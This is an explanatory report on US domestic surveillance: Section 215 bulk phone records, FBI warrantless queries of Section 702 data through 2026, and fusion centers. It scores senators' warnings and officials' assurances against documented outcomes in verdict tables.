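### Warnings from people who knew

Members of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees could learn about the program but could not describe it. Feingold (2009) asked the administration that September to publish basic facts about its use of Section 215. The following week, Senator Richard Durbin complained that a requirement to show some connection to terrorism had disappeared from a bill for reasons "cloaked in secrecy", according to emptywheel's *Liveblog of SJC Reauthorization of Patriot Act* (2009).

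Feingold (2010), in *USA PATRIOT Act Extension*, told the Senate, "Section 215 has been misused. I cannot elaborate". He also warned against granting broad powers and hoping that executive branch lawyers would not stretch them as far as possible.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, gave the best-known warning on May 26, 2011. He said that when Americans find out how the government has secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act, "they will be stunned and they will ...". He said it was almost as if there were two PATRIOT Acts, and that many members of Congress had not read the one that mattered. *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011) has the full text.

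A hint that something is wrong is good evidence if the speaker would be much less likely to give it when nothing is wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener in 2010 saw a 20 percent chance that Section 215 had a serious hidden problem, and that a senator with access to classified information would hint at one 60 percent of the time if it existed and 10 percent of the time if it did not. The hint should raise the listener's estimate to 60 percent, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. If the senator disliked the law so much that he would hint 30 percent of the time even without a problem, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. The second case fits Feingold better, since he had opposed the act from the start.

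The behavior of the program's defenders was stronger evidence, because they had no wish to raise suspicion. In 2005 the Senate unanimously approved the limit that Durbin wanted. According to testimony the Cato Institute published before the leaks, the Justice Department had since resisted such a limit because it would hamper a secret "sensitive collection program".

The hints were also vague. As emptywheel noted, Feingold might have meant bulk collection itself, the 2009 violations or some other misuse. Senator Mark Udall of Colorado was more specific in May 2011, when he warned of "unfettered" access to bulk data such as a cellphone company's phone records. Infowarrior's *There's a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a copy of a news article from that week, also quotes an outsider who guessed that the secret was a "communication-records dragnet". The Justice Department pointed instead to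 testimony about individual items such as hotel and car rental records. A careful reader could have nearly worked out the truth two years before the leaks, but could not have proved it.

Like Church in 1975, the senators had inside knowledge, so their warnings are weaker evidence of forecasting skill. But Wyden's remark about how the public would react was a real forecast.

### Clapper's answer and Snowden's leak

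On March 12, 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier.

On June 5 The Guardian published a FISA court order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Clapper first called his reply the "least untruthful" answer he could have given in public. He later apologized to the intelligence committee, called the answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had not been thinking of Section 215.

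Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention* (2013) judged that the reaction to the leak had largely proved Wyden right. Many Americans were angry, but polls showed a divided public. In a Pew survey taken within days of the leak, 56 percent called the tracking of phone records an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. In a Gallup poll days later, which described the programs differently, 53 percent disapproved.

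### Whether the program was legal and useful

Three of the board's five members concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorize the program. They found that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the government's definition of "relevant" was circular. They also found that the law covered only records a company already had, not a daily supply of new ones, and that it allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain them. The other two members disagreed about the law.

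The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years it had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The program sometimes reassured investigators that a foreign plot had no American connection. It also provided extra leads on known suspects, but those leads mostly duplicated what the FBI was gathering itself.

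President Barack Obama cut the searches from three hops to two that January but kept the program. A year later, the board still listed its call to end the program as "not implemented", according to Common Dreams (2015).

In December 2013 one federal judge found the program probably unconstitutional, and another upheld it 11 days later in a lawsuit brought by the ACLU. The second judge accepted that investigators could not know in advance which records would matter. In May 2015 an appeals court reversed that decision in *ACLU v. Clapper*. It held that Section 215 had never authorized bulk collection, and called the government's reading of "relevant" in the statute "unprecedented and unwarranted". It did not decide whether the program was constitutional.

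Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, which put pressure on Congress to act. The USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day and ended bulk collection that November. From then on, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a FISA court order for each search term. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every call record it had acquired under this narrower system since 2015, because companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It stopped using the system in early 2019, about a year before Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

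### Scale without documented political targeting

The program was larger than most public warnings had suggested. In 2003, Beeson and Jaffer worried about the government obtaining lists of one group's members or one website's visitors, while the NSA was collecting the call records of most of the country. Officials told The Washington Post in 2014 that the NSA's coverage had fallen to less than 30 percent of call records by the previous summer, largely because the agency had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

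No public evidence shows that anyone used the program to target political opponents. The board warned that officials could use such records to "harass, blackmail, or intimidate", but saw no sign that anyone at the NSA was doing so. That finding deserves considerable weight because the board could read classified files, but it is not conclusive because the FISA court did not require logs of searches within earlier results. The court's rules also left some room for political judgments, since an American's attendance at a rally or a mosque could count toward suspicion as long as it was not the only basis.

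The closest documented case involves a different surveillance power. In 2014 The Intercept reported from Snowden's files that the government had monitored the email accounts of five prominent Muslim Americans, including a civil rights leader and a professor, between 2002 and 2008. The files do not show why they were monitored, so they do not prove that religion or politics was the reason.

In September 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 substantiated cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's systems, most of them involving partners or love interests. None is known to have involved the bulk phone records. One man looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A woman checked a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone because she suspected an affair. The agency learned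 of several cases only because the employee confessed, so 12 is a minimum.

### Officials' claims about safety

In June 2013 Alexander said that NSA surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist plots, and officials soon put the number at 54. That total covered both the phone program and Section 702, which allows the NSA to collect foreigners' messages from American companies. At a Senate hearing that October, Alexander agreed that not all 54 were plots and that only 13 had any link to the United States. He credited the phone program with one or perhaps two.

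The main example was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali terrorist group. In 2020 an appeals court upheld his conviction but ruled that the bulk collection had broken the law. The judges, who had read the classified file, also indicated that officials' public statements had been misleading about the program's role in his case.

Opponents of reform predicted serious harm. The ACLU's *The Government Is Abusing Its Surveillance Powers* quotes Patrick Kelly of the FBI, who said in 2013 that narrower powers would leave officials "a lot less effective" at preventing attacks. Senator Mitch McConnell said it was "the worst possible time to be tying our hands". Senator Marco Rubio said that if the terrorist group ISIS had lobbyists, they would have spent millions to support the 2015 law.

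The ACLU, which had sued to end the program, concluded that nothing happened after it stopped. But there were attacks, including one in San Bernardino, California, where a married couple killed 14 people three days after bulk collection ended. No public evidence shows that the old program would have exposed them. The best evidence against the forecasts of harm is that the NSA voluntarily gave up the replacement system. In 2020 the oversight board reported that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice produced information the FBI did not already have. The missing records could have caused a failure that is still secret, but officials have had good reason to publicize one.

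### Did people censor themselves?

Surveillance can also do harm by discouraging people from reading or saying lawful things. That can happen only if they suspect someone is watching, so researchers compared people's behavior before and after June 2013.

Alex Marthews, who ran a privacy group, and Catherine Tucker, an economist at MIT, had people rate how likely each of 282 Google search terms was to get a user into trouble. Many of the terms came from a Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media. Marthews and Tucker then tracked searches for the terms through 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. US searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 percent, according to Tucker's summary in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014). Tucker had expected no effect. StatsChat's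 *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and called a claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". The study used Google's index of search interest, which does not identify who stopped searching or why.

In 2016, Jon Penney, a legal scholar, found a larger effect on Wikipedia. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism terms on the same department's list, such as "dirty bomb", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. He fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, then measured the gap between them. Views dropped immediately by more than 30 percent. The drop was just under 25 percent without the article on Hamas, whose traffic had soared during two wars in Gaza.

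Much of this drop may have had other causes. Views of Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent over the same period, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points to explain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall. Penney also compared 30 of the more sensitive terrorism articles with a group on domestic security agencies. In one version of the test, views of the terrorism articles fell by 26 percent and views of the security agency articles by 19 percent, though the second fall was not statistically significant. In a version that corrected for correlation between consecutive months, the falls were 25 and 7 percent.

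Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views of the terrorism articles kept declining after June 2013 only if the Hamas article is excluded. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted that the article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, so they cannot rule out the move to phones as the explanation for the decline. Together, the two studies make it likely that some readers censored themselves in the summer of 2013, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

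### Verdicts

The table shows scores for Feingold's 2010 speech and Wyden's 2011 speech. "Insider" marks a speaker who already had access to classified information about the program. The last two rows are official claims about safety rather than abuse.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Feingold (insider) | Section 215 has been misused | Supporters said in 2005 that it never had been | Daily violations of court orders, 2006–09 | 2013 | Confirmed |
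| 2010 | Feingold (insider) | Executive branch lawyers will stretch broad powers | None | "Relevant" covered call records in bulk | 2013 | Confirmed |
| 2011 | Wyden (insider) | The secret reading of the act differs from the public one | It yields items such as hotel and car rental records | Bulk collection, which an appeals court ruled unlawful | 2013–15 | Confirmed |
| 2011 | Wyden (insider) | The secret will come out | None | Snowden's leak | 2013 | Confirmed |
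| 2011 | Wyden (insider) | Americans will be stunned and angry | None | Polls showed a divided public | 2013 | Partly confirmed |
| 2011 | Wyden (insider) | The public and Congress will insist on reform | None | USA FREEDOM Act | 2015 | Confirmed |
| 2011 | Wyden (insider) | Lost trust will make the agencies less effective | None | No public measure | None | Not yet testable |
| 2001 | Senator Dianne Feinstein, quoted by Just Security | Assurance: expiry dates will be a "valuable check" on abuse | n/a | Congress renewed Section 215 repeatedly, but the 2015 deadline helped to force reform | 2013–15 | Partly confirmed |
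| 2004 | Bush | Assurance: wiretaps require a court order | n/a | The NSA was wiretapping without one | 2005 | Not confirmed |
| 2013 | Clapper | Assurance: the NSA does not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans | n/a | It collected their call records daily | 2013 | Not confirmed |
| 2013 | Litt | Assurance: agents check phone records only for a "carefully circumscribed purpose" | n/a | Searches began with terrorism suspects, but analysts could search the results more widely | 2014 | Partly confirmed |
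| 2013 | Alexander | Surveillance helped to prevent 54 plots | n/a | Not all were plots; the phone program mattered in one or two | 2013–14 | Not confirmed |
| 2013–15 | Kelly, McConnell and Rubio | Reform will make attacks harder to prevent | n/a | No attack publicly traced to the change; the NSA dropped the replacement | By 2020 | Not confirmed |

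## FBI searches of foreign-intelligence data for Americans, 2008 to 2026

When Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, it left alone a program that collects the contents of calls and messages. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in July 2008, gave a legal basis to much of the wiretapping that Bush had ordered without a court's approval. It works like this:

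1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court a certification. It describes the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching messages. The court approves these rules, not the individual targets.
2. Analysts choose foreigners who they reasonably believe are abroad, and enter each target's phone number or email address.
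3. American phone and internet companies have to hand over the targets' communications, including those with people in the United States.
4. The agencies store what they receive. Their staff can then query it for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

Section 702 surveillance had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI receives unfiltered messages for only about 3 percent of them, those connected to its national security investigations, according to PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). PCLOB is the oversight board that reviewed the phone program in 2014, but the new report represents only its staff's views because the board no longer has enough members to vote.

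Under the FBI's rules, a search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that aim, and rest on specific facts suggesting that it will succeed. Until 2024, agents could also search for evidence of ordinary crimes.

### Warnings of a way around the warrant

Critics feared that Section 702 would let investigators read an American's messages without a judge's order by searching for them among messages collected from foreigners. According to emptywheel (2019), critics gave such warnings for twelve years before the FBI made even minimal changes.

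Feingold made three checkable predictions during the Senate debate in mid-2008. He said the law would let the government collect all communications between the United States and the rest of the world. He expected "reverse targeting", in which officials name a foreigner as the target in order to listen to an American. He also argued that internal privacy rules would not protect Americans whose messages the agencies collected. Earlier that year, he and two other senators had proposed restricting access to messages involving people in the United States, but the Senate voted it down.

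In a 2012 committee report, Wyden and Udall warned more specifically of a loophole that agencies could use to get around warrant protections and search for the communications of a potentially large number of Americans. Both sat on the intelligence committee, so this was another warning from insiders.

Supporters of the law were confident that it would not be abused. Senator Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, said in 2008 that there was nothing to fear "unless you have Al Qaeda on your speed dial". In the 2012 committee report, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies promised "strict compliance" with the rules for queries, and denied that queries were a way to avoid getting a court order. In 2014 PCLOB concluded that the program would be "a relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent", because the law forbids targeting Americans.

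The legal dispute is about whether a query counts as a separate search. The government argues that agents may look through information they already hold lawfully. Three federal appeals courts have accepted the collection of Americans' messages with foreign targets, but one of them ruled in 2019 that querying those messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A trial judge in the same case later found that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching without a warrant, as Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* recounts.

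### From few known violations to 278,000

According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), Justice Department lawyers found no significant problems with the FBI's queries for the first several years, but found a growing number of violations from about 2016. They blamed many of these violations on agents' "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules.

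The early lack of known violations is only weak evidence that agents followed the rules, because the lawyers checked only samples and the FBI's records did not separate searches for Americans from searches for foreigners. Agents may have become more careless after 2016, or the lawyers may have become better at finding violations.

In March 2017, against the advice of its lawyers, the FBI queried more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its buildings and computer systems. It ran them as a batch, with one justification for all the search terms. Batches make violation counts hard to interpret, because one bad decision can count as tens of thousands of improper queries.

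Judge James Boasberg of the FISA court ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's querying procedures, as agents carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government published his opinion a year later. In 2019 the FBI began requiring a written reason for searches about Americans, but the violations continued. In November 2020 Boasberg wrote of "apparent widespread violations". Agents had searched the data for information about people who wanted to join a community outreach program, repairmen who needed to enter an FBI office, and crime victims.

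The largest figure, more than 278,000 improper queries, comes from an April 2022 opinion by Judge Rudolph Contreras that became public in May 2023. The table shows three of the best-known groups of searches in the opinion, along with the 2017 batch.

| Whom the FBI searched for | Queries | FBI's reason | Factual basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access to FBI buildings and systems | More than 70,000 | Apparently to vet them | Too weak for the bureau's own lawyers |
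| Donors to a congressional campaign | More than 19,000 | The campaign was a target of foreign influence | Enough for eight of the search terms |
| Presumed Americans, after the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 | 23,132 | Possible foreign influence | None |
| People arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020 | 133 | Possible links to terrorism | None |

An FBI audit found that 18 percent of the queries it checked from April 2020 to March 2021 did not follow the rules. That is more than twice the rate for national security letters, where inspectors found possible violations in 7.5 percent of their sample.

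The public learned of the 2017 batch after about two and a half years and of the protest searches after about three. Most programs the Church Committee exposed had stayed secret much longer. Congress had required the government to review significant FISA court opinions for release, so these opinions became public without a leak.

### Misunderstanding, carelessness or politics

Most of the documented violations look like misunderstanding. Agents treated the foreign-intelligence data as another database to check when a name came up, like criminal records. The court's examples of repairmen and crime victims fit this explanation, since nobody had a political reason to search for them.

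Carelessness and bad software made the problem worse. Until 2021 the FBI's system included Section 702 data in a search unless the agent opted out, so an agent who meant to check ordinary case files could search foreign-intelligence data without noticing. A few cases were more personal, including one in Boasberg's 2018 opinion in which someone at the bureau searched for himself, his colleagues and his relatives.

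It is harder to decide whether the searches for protesters and donors were political targeting. The FBI searched for the 133 protesters because they had been arrested at or around political demonstrations, and it had no evidence connecting them to terrorism. But it ran far more searches in connection with the Capitol riot, on people whose politics were very different. This suggests that the FBI searched indiscriminately rather than to benefit one party, though it doesn't rule out a general suspicion of people who protest.

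In the donor case, the analyst claimed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, so the donors may have been potential victims rather than suspects. Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported on both cases and noted the court's finding that nobody opened any unfiltered messages as a result of the Capitol queries. An improper query breaks the rules even if it returns nothing, but it does less harm than reading someone's email.

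Contreras's next opinion, from April 2023, described searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. The state judge had complained to the FBI about civil rights violations by a local police chief. The opinion gives no evidence that the FBI was retaliating, but the search was improper whatever the motive.

These opinions show that the FBI repeatedly searched for people involved in politics without a good reason, though none contains proof that it searched for someone because of their beliefs. PCLOB was therefore too reassuring in 2014. It had focused on who could be a target, but the problems arose when the FBI later searched the collected messages.

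### The reforms and the evidence that they worked

The FBI changed its software in 2021 so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In 2022 it required approval for sensitive searches, such as those about politicians or journalists, and in 2023 it set escalating penalties for employees who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence.

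In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which wrote many of these rules into law. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must audit each one within 180 days. The act also bans most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime. An amendment to require a warrant failed in the House by one vote.

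The reported number of searches for Americans fell steeply.

| Year | Reported queries | How complete the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Counts repeated searches for the same person |
| 2022 | About 200,000, or 119,383 by a newer method | The newer method leaves out repeats |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Newer method |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Leaves out searches through a filtering tool |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Same |

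The full drop from 3.4 million queries in 2021 exaggerates the change in agents' behavior. About 1.9 million of those queries came from a few batches about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure, and the Justice Department found those queries proper. A new counting method accounts for some of the rest of the drop. However, the counts for 2022 and 2023 used the same method and still fell from 119,383 to 57,094, and no one has suggested that the filtering tool explains all of that decline.

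Compliance also improved. The FBI audited queries made after the 2021 changes and found that 96 percent followed the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported a compliance rate of 98.5 percent for April to November 2024. In October 2025, the inspector general concluded that the bureau no longer seemed to be doing the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years earlier. Most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes such as typing errors.

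The inspector general had only one year of data under the new law and declined to say the improvement would last. He was also cautious because the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and was about to lose its independence within the bureau. He relied heavily on the Justice Department's own oversight reports, which could cover only queries the FBI had recorded.

Some FBI employees told the inspector general that agents were now avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork and fear of punishment, and that they might miss a threat as a result. Nobody has publicly traced an attack to a search an agent failed to run.

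Sensitive queries, which concern political, religious or media figures and organizations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, while total queries rose by only about a third. That increase might worry critics. Such a query can be entirely proper, for example when foreign spies are trying to hack a member of Congress, but the public doesn't know who the 839 queries concerned.

The 2024 law also required more kinds of companies to help with the surveillance. Opponents warned that the new definition could reach almost any business with access to communications equipment. The government told PCLOB that it had used the definition only in the narrow way it had promised Congress. That is mildly reassuring, but it is the government's own account, and the power is only two years old.

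### Searches that nobody counted

In August 2024, four months after the reform law passed, Justice Department lawyers learned that the FBI had been using a tool called the "advanced filter function". An agent reviewing a foreign target's messages could open a menu of the people in contact with that target, including some Americans, and select one to see that person's messages.

The FBI regarded this as sorting messages rather than a new query, but the Justice Department eventually found that the selections "resulted in queries of raw information", according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025. By then agents had probably run these searches without the approvals or written reasons that the new law required, and the Justice Department had not audited them. Its lawyers told the FISA court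 that they lacked the historical data to check whether the searches were proper.

The public learned of this from the FISA court's opinion of March 18, 2025, which ODNI (2025) released that September. Just Security correctly argued that the reported figures of 5,518 searches for Americans in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025 are therefore unreliable, and that the true numbers are unknown. The 98.5 percent compliance rate is unreliable for the same reason.

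The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) gave a milder interpretation, in which agents were narrowing results they had already obtained and nobody at first thought of that as a separate query. This makes deliberate evasion less likely, but the searches were no less intrusive, because the menu listed people whose messages the FBI already had. By contrast, between 62 and 98 percent of ordinary queries concern Americans with no messages in the database, according to government statistics.

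A falling count of violations is weak evidence of improvement unless the system logs every query. Suppose that agents ran 5,500 recorded queries with a violation rate of 1.5 percent, and another 5,500 unrecorded ones through the filter with the 18 percent rate of 2020–21. The recorded queries would include about 83 violations and the unrecorded ones 990, so the true rate would be nearly 10 percent. The figures for the unrecorded queries are invented, and the real ones could be much better or worse.

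### A secret ruling and an expired law

On March 17, 2026, the FISA court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. The judge also objected to tools that agencies use to filter the collected messages, according to an April New York Times report recounted in The American Prospect (2026). Citing press reports, the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) said that the FBI had been using a second filtering tool without following the 2024 rules, and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, had not seen the court's opinion.

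That June, Wyden (2026), who had read it, told other senators that it "describes serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. As with his hints about the phone program, outsiders can't tell exactly what he means.

As of early December, the government had still not released the opinion. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, had asked for it by May 15. The law required its release within 180 days, by September 13, and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that officials had missed that deadline too. They had published the previous year's opinion two days before its deadline. EPIC sued to obtain the new opinion on November 24.

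No public version of the ruling was available when Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702. Support among Democrats collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyal ally who worked in housing finance, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The Senate failed to extend the law on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*. Six days later the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans voting against it (*House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026)). Section 702 expired on June 12.

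Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's latest one-year approval runs out. Companies still have to hand over messages until March 17, 2027.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore Section 702. Some supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expected "a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027 (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden wanted major reforms first and said he had never felt so close to getting them (Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Congress had not renewed the law by early December.

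Officials warned in their November letter that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad. They have good evidence that the program is useful, since 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it in 2025. But their warning is about losing the program, which hasn't happened yet. An attack in the six months after June 12, or the absence of one, would not prove whether they were right.

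### Verdicts

The table scores Feingold's 2008 predictions, Wyden and Udall's 2012 warning, and the 2024 warning about the wider range of companies. Reverse targeting is scored "not confirmed" because reviewers with classified access have found that the agencies almost always follow the rules for choosing targets. The FBI also had little need for it, since it could search the collected data for the American afterward.

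| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Feingold | The government can collect all communications between the US and other countries | Only foreigners abroad are targets | A very large program, but limited to about 350,000 chosen targets | Yearly | Not confirmed |
| 2008 | Feingold | Officials will target foreigners in order to listen to Americans | The law forbids it | No known pattern of this | None | Not confirmed |
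| 2008 | Feingold | Internal rules will not protect Americans' messages | The agencies have privacy rules | More than 278,000 improper queries | 2019–23 | Confirmed |
| 2012 | Wyden and Udall (insiders) | Agencies could search for many Americans' messages without a warrant | Queries are not a way around court orders | Up to 3.4 million queries in 2021 | 2022 | Confirmed |
| 2024 | Opponents of the reform law | The government could make almost any business help with surveillance | It will use the definition narrowly | Narrow use so far, by the government's own account | None | Not yet testable |
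| 2008 | Bond | Assurance: nothing to fear without al-Qaeda "on your speed dial" | n/a | Searches for donors, protesters and crime victims | 2021–23 | Not confirmed |
| 2012 | Justice Department and intelligence agencies | Assurance: "strict compliance" with the rules for queries | n/a | Nearly one in five sampled FBI queries broke them in 2020–21 | 2019–23 | Not confirmed |
| 2014 | PCLOB | Assurance: the program is poorly suited to repressing dissent | n/a | No proof of political motives, but baseless searches for protesters | 2023 | Partly confirmed |
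| 2026 | PCLOB staff | Assurance: the 2024 reforms appear to be working | n/a | Better recorded compliance, but uncounted searches and a secret ruling | None | Not yet testable |
| 2026 | Intelligence officials | Delay in restoring the law will endanger lives | n/a | Collection continues until March 2027 | None | Not yet testable |

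## Fusion centers, 2003 to 2026

A fusion center is a state or regional office where police, federal agencies and sometimes private companies pool information about crimes and threats. Unlike the Section 702 program, fusion centers rely largely on information from local police. States began opening them around 2003 because local police felt the FBI was still telling them too little about terrorism after the September 11 attacks. There were 43 centers by December 2007 and 80 by 2022.

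States and cities run the centers, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Justice Department provide grants, staff and access to federal data. When Congress asked in 2007 who was in charge, a DHS official answered that "fusion centers are in charge of fusion centers". Most centers soon expanded from terrorism to "all crimes" and then "all hazards", because police in places that didn't expect an attack saw little reason to join a center focused on terrorism.

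### How a suspicious activity report travels

Much of the centers' early work involved suspicious activity reports, which describe behavior that might be connected to terrorism but is often perfectly legal. In March 2008 the Los Angeles police ordered officers to report any of 65 behaviors. According to the ACLU (2008), the list included using binoculars, taking notes and taking pictures "with no apparent esthetic value". A report typically moves in four steps:

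1. An officer writes down what someone did, often with details that identify the person.
2. The officer's department decides whether the behavior might involve terrorism. If so, it sends the report to the fusion center.
3. An analyst at the center compares the report with a national list of warning signs. If it fits, the analyst can enter it in a federal system, such as the FBI's eGuardian, that agencies elsewhere can search.
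4. An FBI terrorism task force follows it up. In 2007 the bureau's policy was to leave no terrorism lead unaddressed, so even a report that the analyst considered worthless could lead to an investigation.

A federal regulation allows police intelligence systems to keep information about a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a crime. Suspicious activity reports don't have to meet that standard. Five US citizens sued over the difference. Police had reported one of them, a convert to Islam, as a "suspicious male subject in possession of flight simulator game". In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled for the government, accepting that the reports serve a different purpose from criminal intelligence files. Police therefore don't break the rules merely by filing a report on an innocent photographer.

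### The ACLU's warnings

Two ACLU employees, one of them a former FBI agent, wrote the founding warning about the centers. German and Stanley (2007), in *What’s Wrong With Fusion Centers?*, objected to five things:

- Nobody clearly controls the centers. Staff from different levels of government can choose whichever privacy or open-records law restricts them least, which German and Stanley called "policy shopping".
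- Private companies take part. They could use police information against critics or competitors, and wider access makes a data breach more likely.
- Some centers include soldiers, who could drift into police work that an 1878 law generally forbids.
- Federal guidelines encourage centers to combine many kinds of data and search them for threats. This will flag many innocent people and waste investigators' time on false leads.
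- Secrecy will hide incompetence and misconduct, and keep useful information from the police who need it.

German and Stanley used arithmetic to support the fourth objection. If 1,000 terrorists live among 300 million other people, and a computer system classifies 99 percent of each group correctly, it will flag 990 terrorists and 3 million innocent people. Only about one in 3,000 of the people it flags will be a terrorist.

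They also accepted that sharing information was necessary and that many centers raised no privacy problems. They were less restrained in their July 2008 update, where they predicted that suspicious activity reports would produce "an ocean of data about innocent individuals" and enable racial profiling. They also warned that the new system could create a "total surveillance society".

In its update, the ACLU said that news reports had already confirmed many of its 2007 warnings. Its most dramatic example was a group of military reservists and police officers who had stolen classified files, some of them about the surveillance of Muslims in Southern California. One leader of the group had co-founded an early fusion center in Los Angeles. This example should not count as a successful prediction, because the thefts began in 2001 and a San Diego newspaper reported on them two months before the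 ACLU's first report.

In Maryland, undercover state police spied on peace activists and death penalty opponents for more than 14 months. Although the officers consistently reported that the activists were obeying the law, one activist was listed in a federal database under the heading "Terrorism—anti-government". Maryland's fusion center could search that database, but there is no evidence that it knew about the spying.

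### Voters and students as warning signs

Better evidence appeared in early 2009. In February, the ACLU drew public attention to a fusion center that had encouraged inquiries into lobbying groups and antiwar activists. The same month, Missouri's center sent police a report on the militia movement. It said militia members were "usually supporters" of Ron Paul, Bob Barr or Chuck Baldwin, who had all run for president in 2008. After the report leaked in March, state officials withdrew it and apologized to the three men.

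Another leaked document, a terrorism threat assessment by Virginia's center, described colleges as places where almost every type of extremist group could recruit. It mentioned the state's historically black colleges in its discussion of possible threats.

Both documents contain the mistake that German and Stanley illustrated with arithmetic, although no computer was involved. Even if most militia members supported Paul, hardly any of the million or so people who voted for him in the 2008 primaries belonged to a militia. The documents confirm that centers treated lawful politics as a sign of danger, but they don't show that police stopped or investigated anyone as a result.

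### The Senate study of 2012

The most systematic evidence is a two-year bipartisan study that the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published in October 2012. Subcommittee staff read 610 draft intelligence reports that DHS officials had written from fusion center information between April 2009 and April 2010.

DHS reviewers had canceled 188 of the draft reports, or 31 percent, because they contained nothing useful or might violate rules protecting Americans' privacy. One described two men acting suspiciously in a bass boat near the Mexican border. Others covered a Muslim group's reading list and American citizens who spoke at mosques, according to Security Magazine.

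DHS published 386 unclassified reports from the period, and only 94, or 24 percent, had any connection to terrorism. Many came out months late, and some repeated news that was already public. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot.

DHS could not say how much it had spent on the centers since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Senator Tom Coburn's office, which had initiated the inquiry, said the centers had "too often wasted money and stepped on Americans' civil liberties".

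DHS reviewers had raised privacy or civil liberties concerns about just over 40 of the drafts in the study, or about 7 percent, which gives a rough estimate of how often drafts were improper. These were only possible violations, and the reviewers stopped the drafts before other agencies could read them. But DHS kept copies of the canceled reports, including information about Americans that it may have had no right to store.

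DHS and the subcommittee's parent committee immediately attacked the study. DHS called it outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The committee said the centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", as Dansky (2012) recounted for the ACLU.

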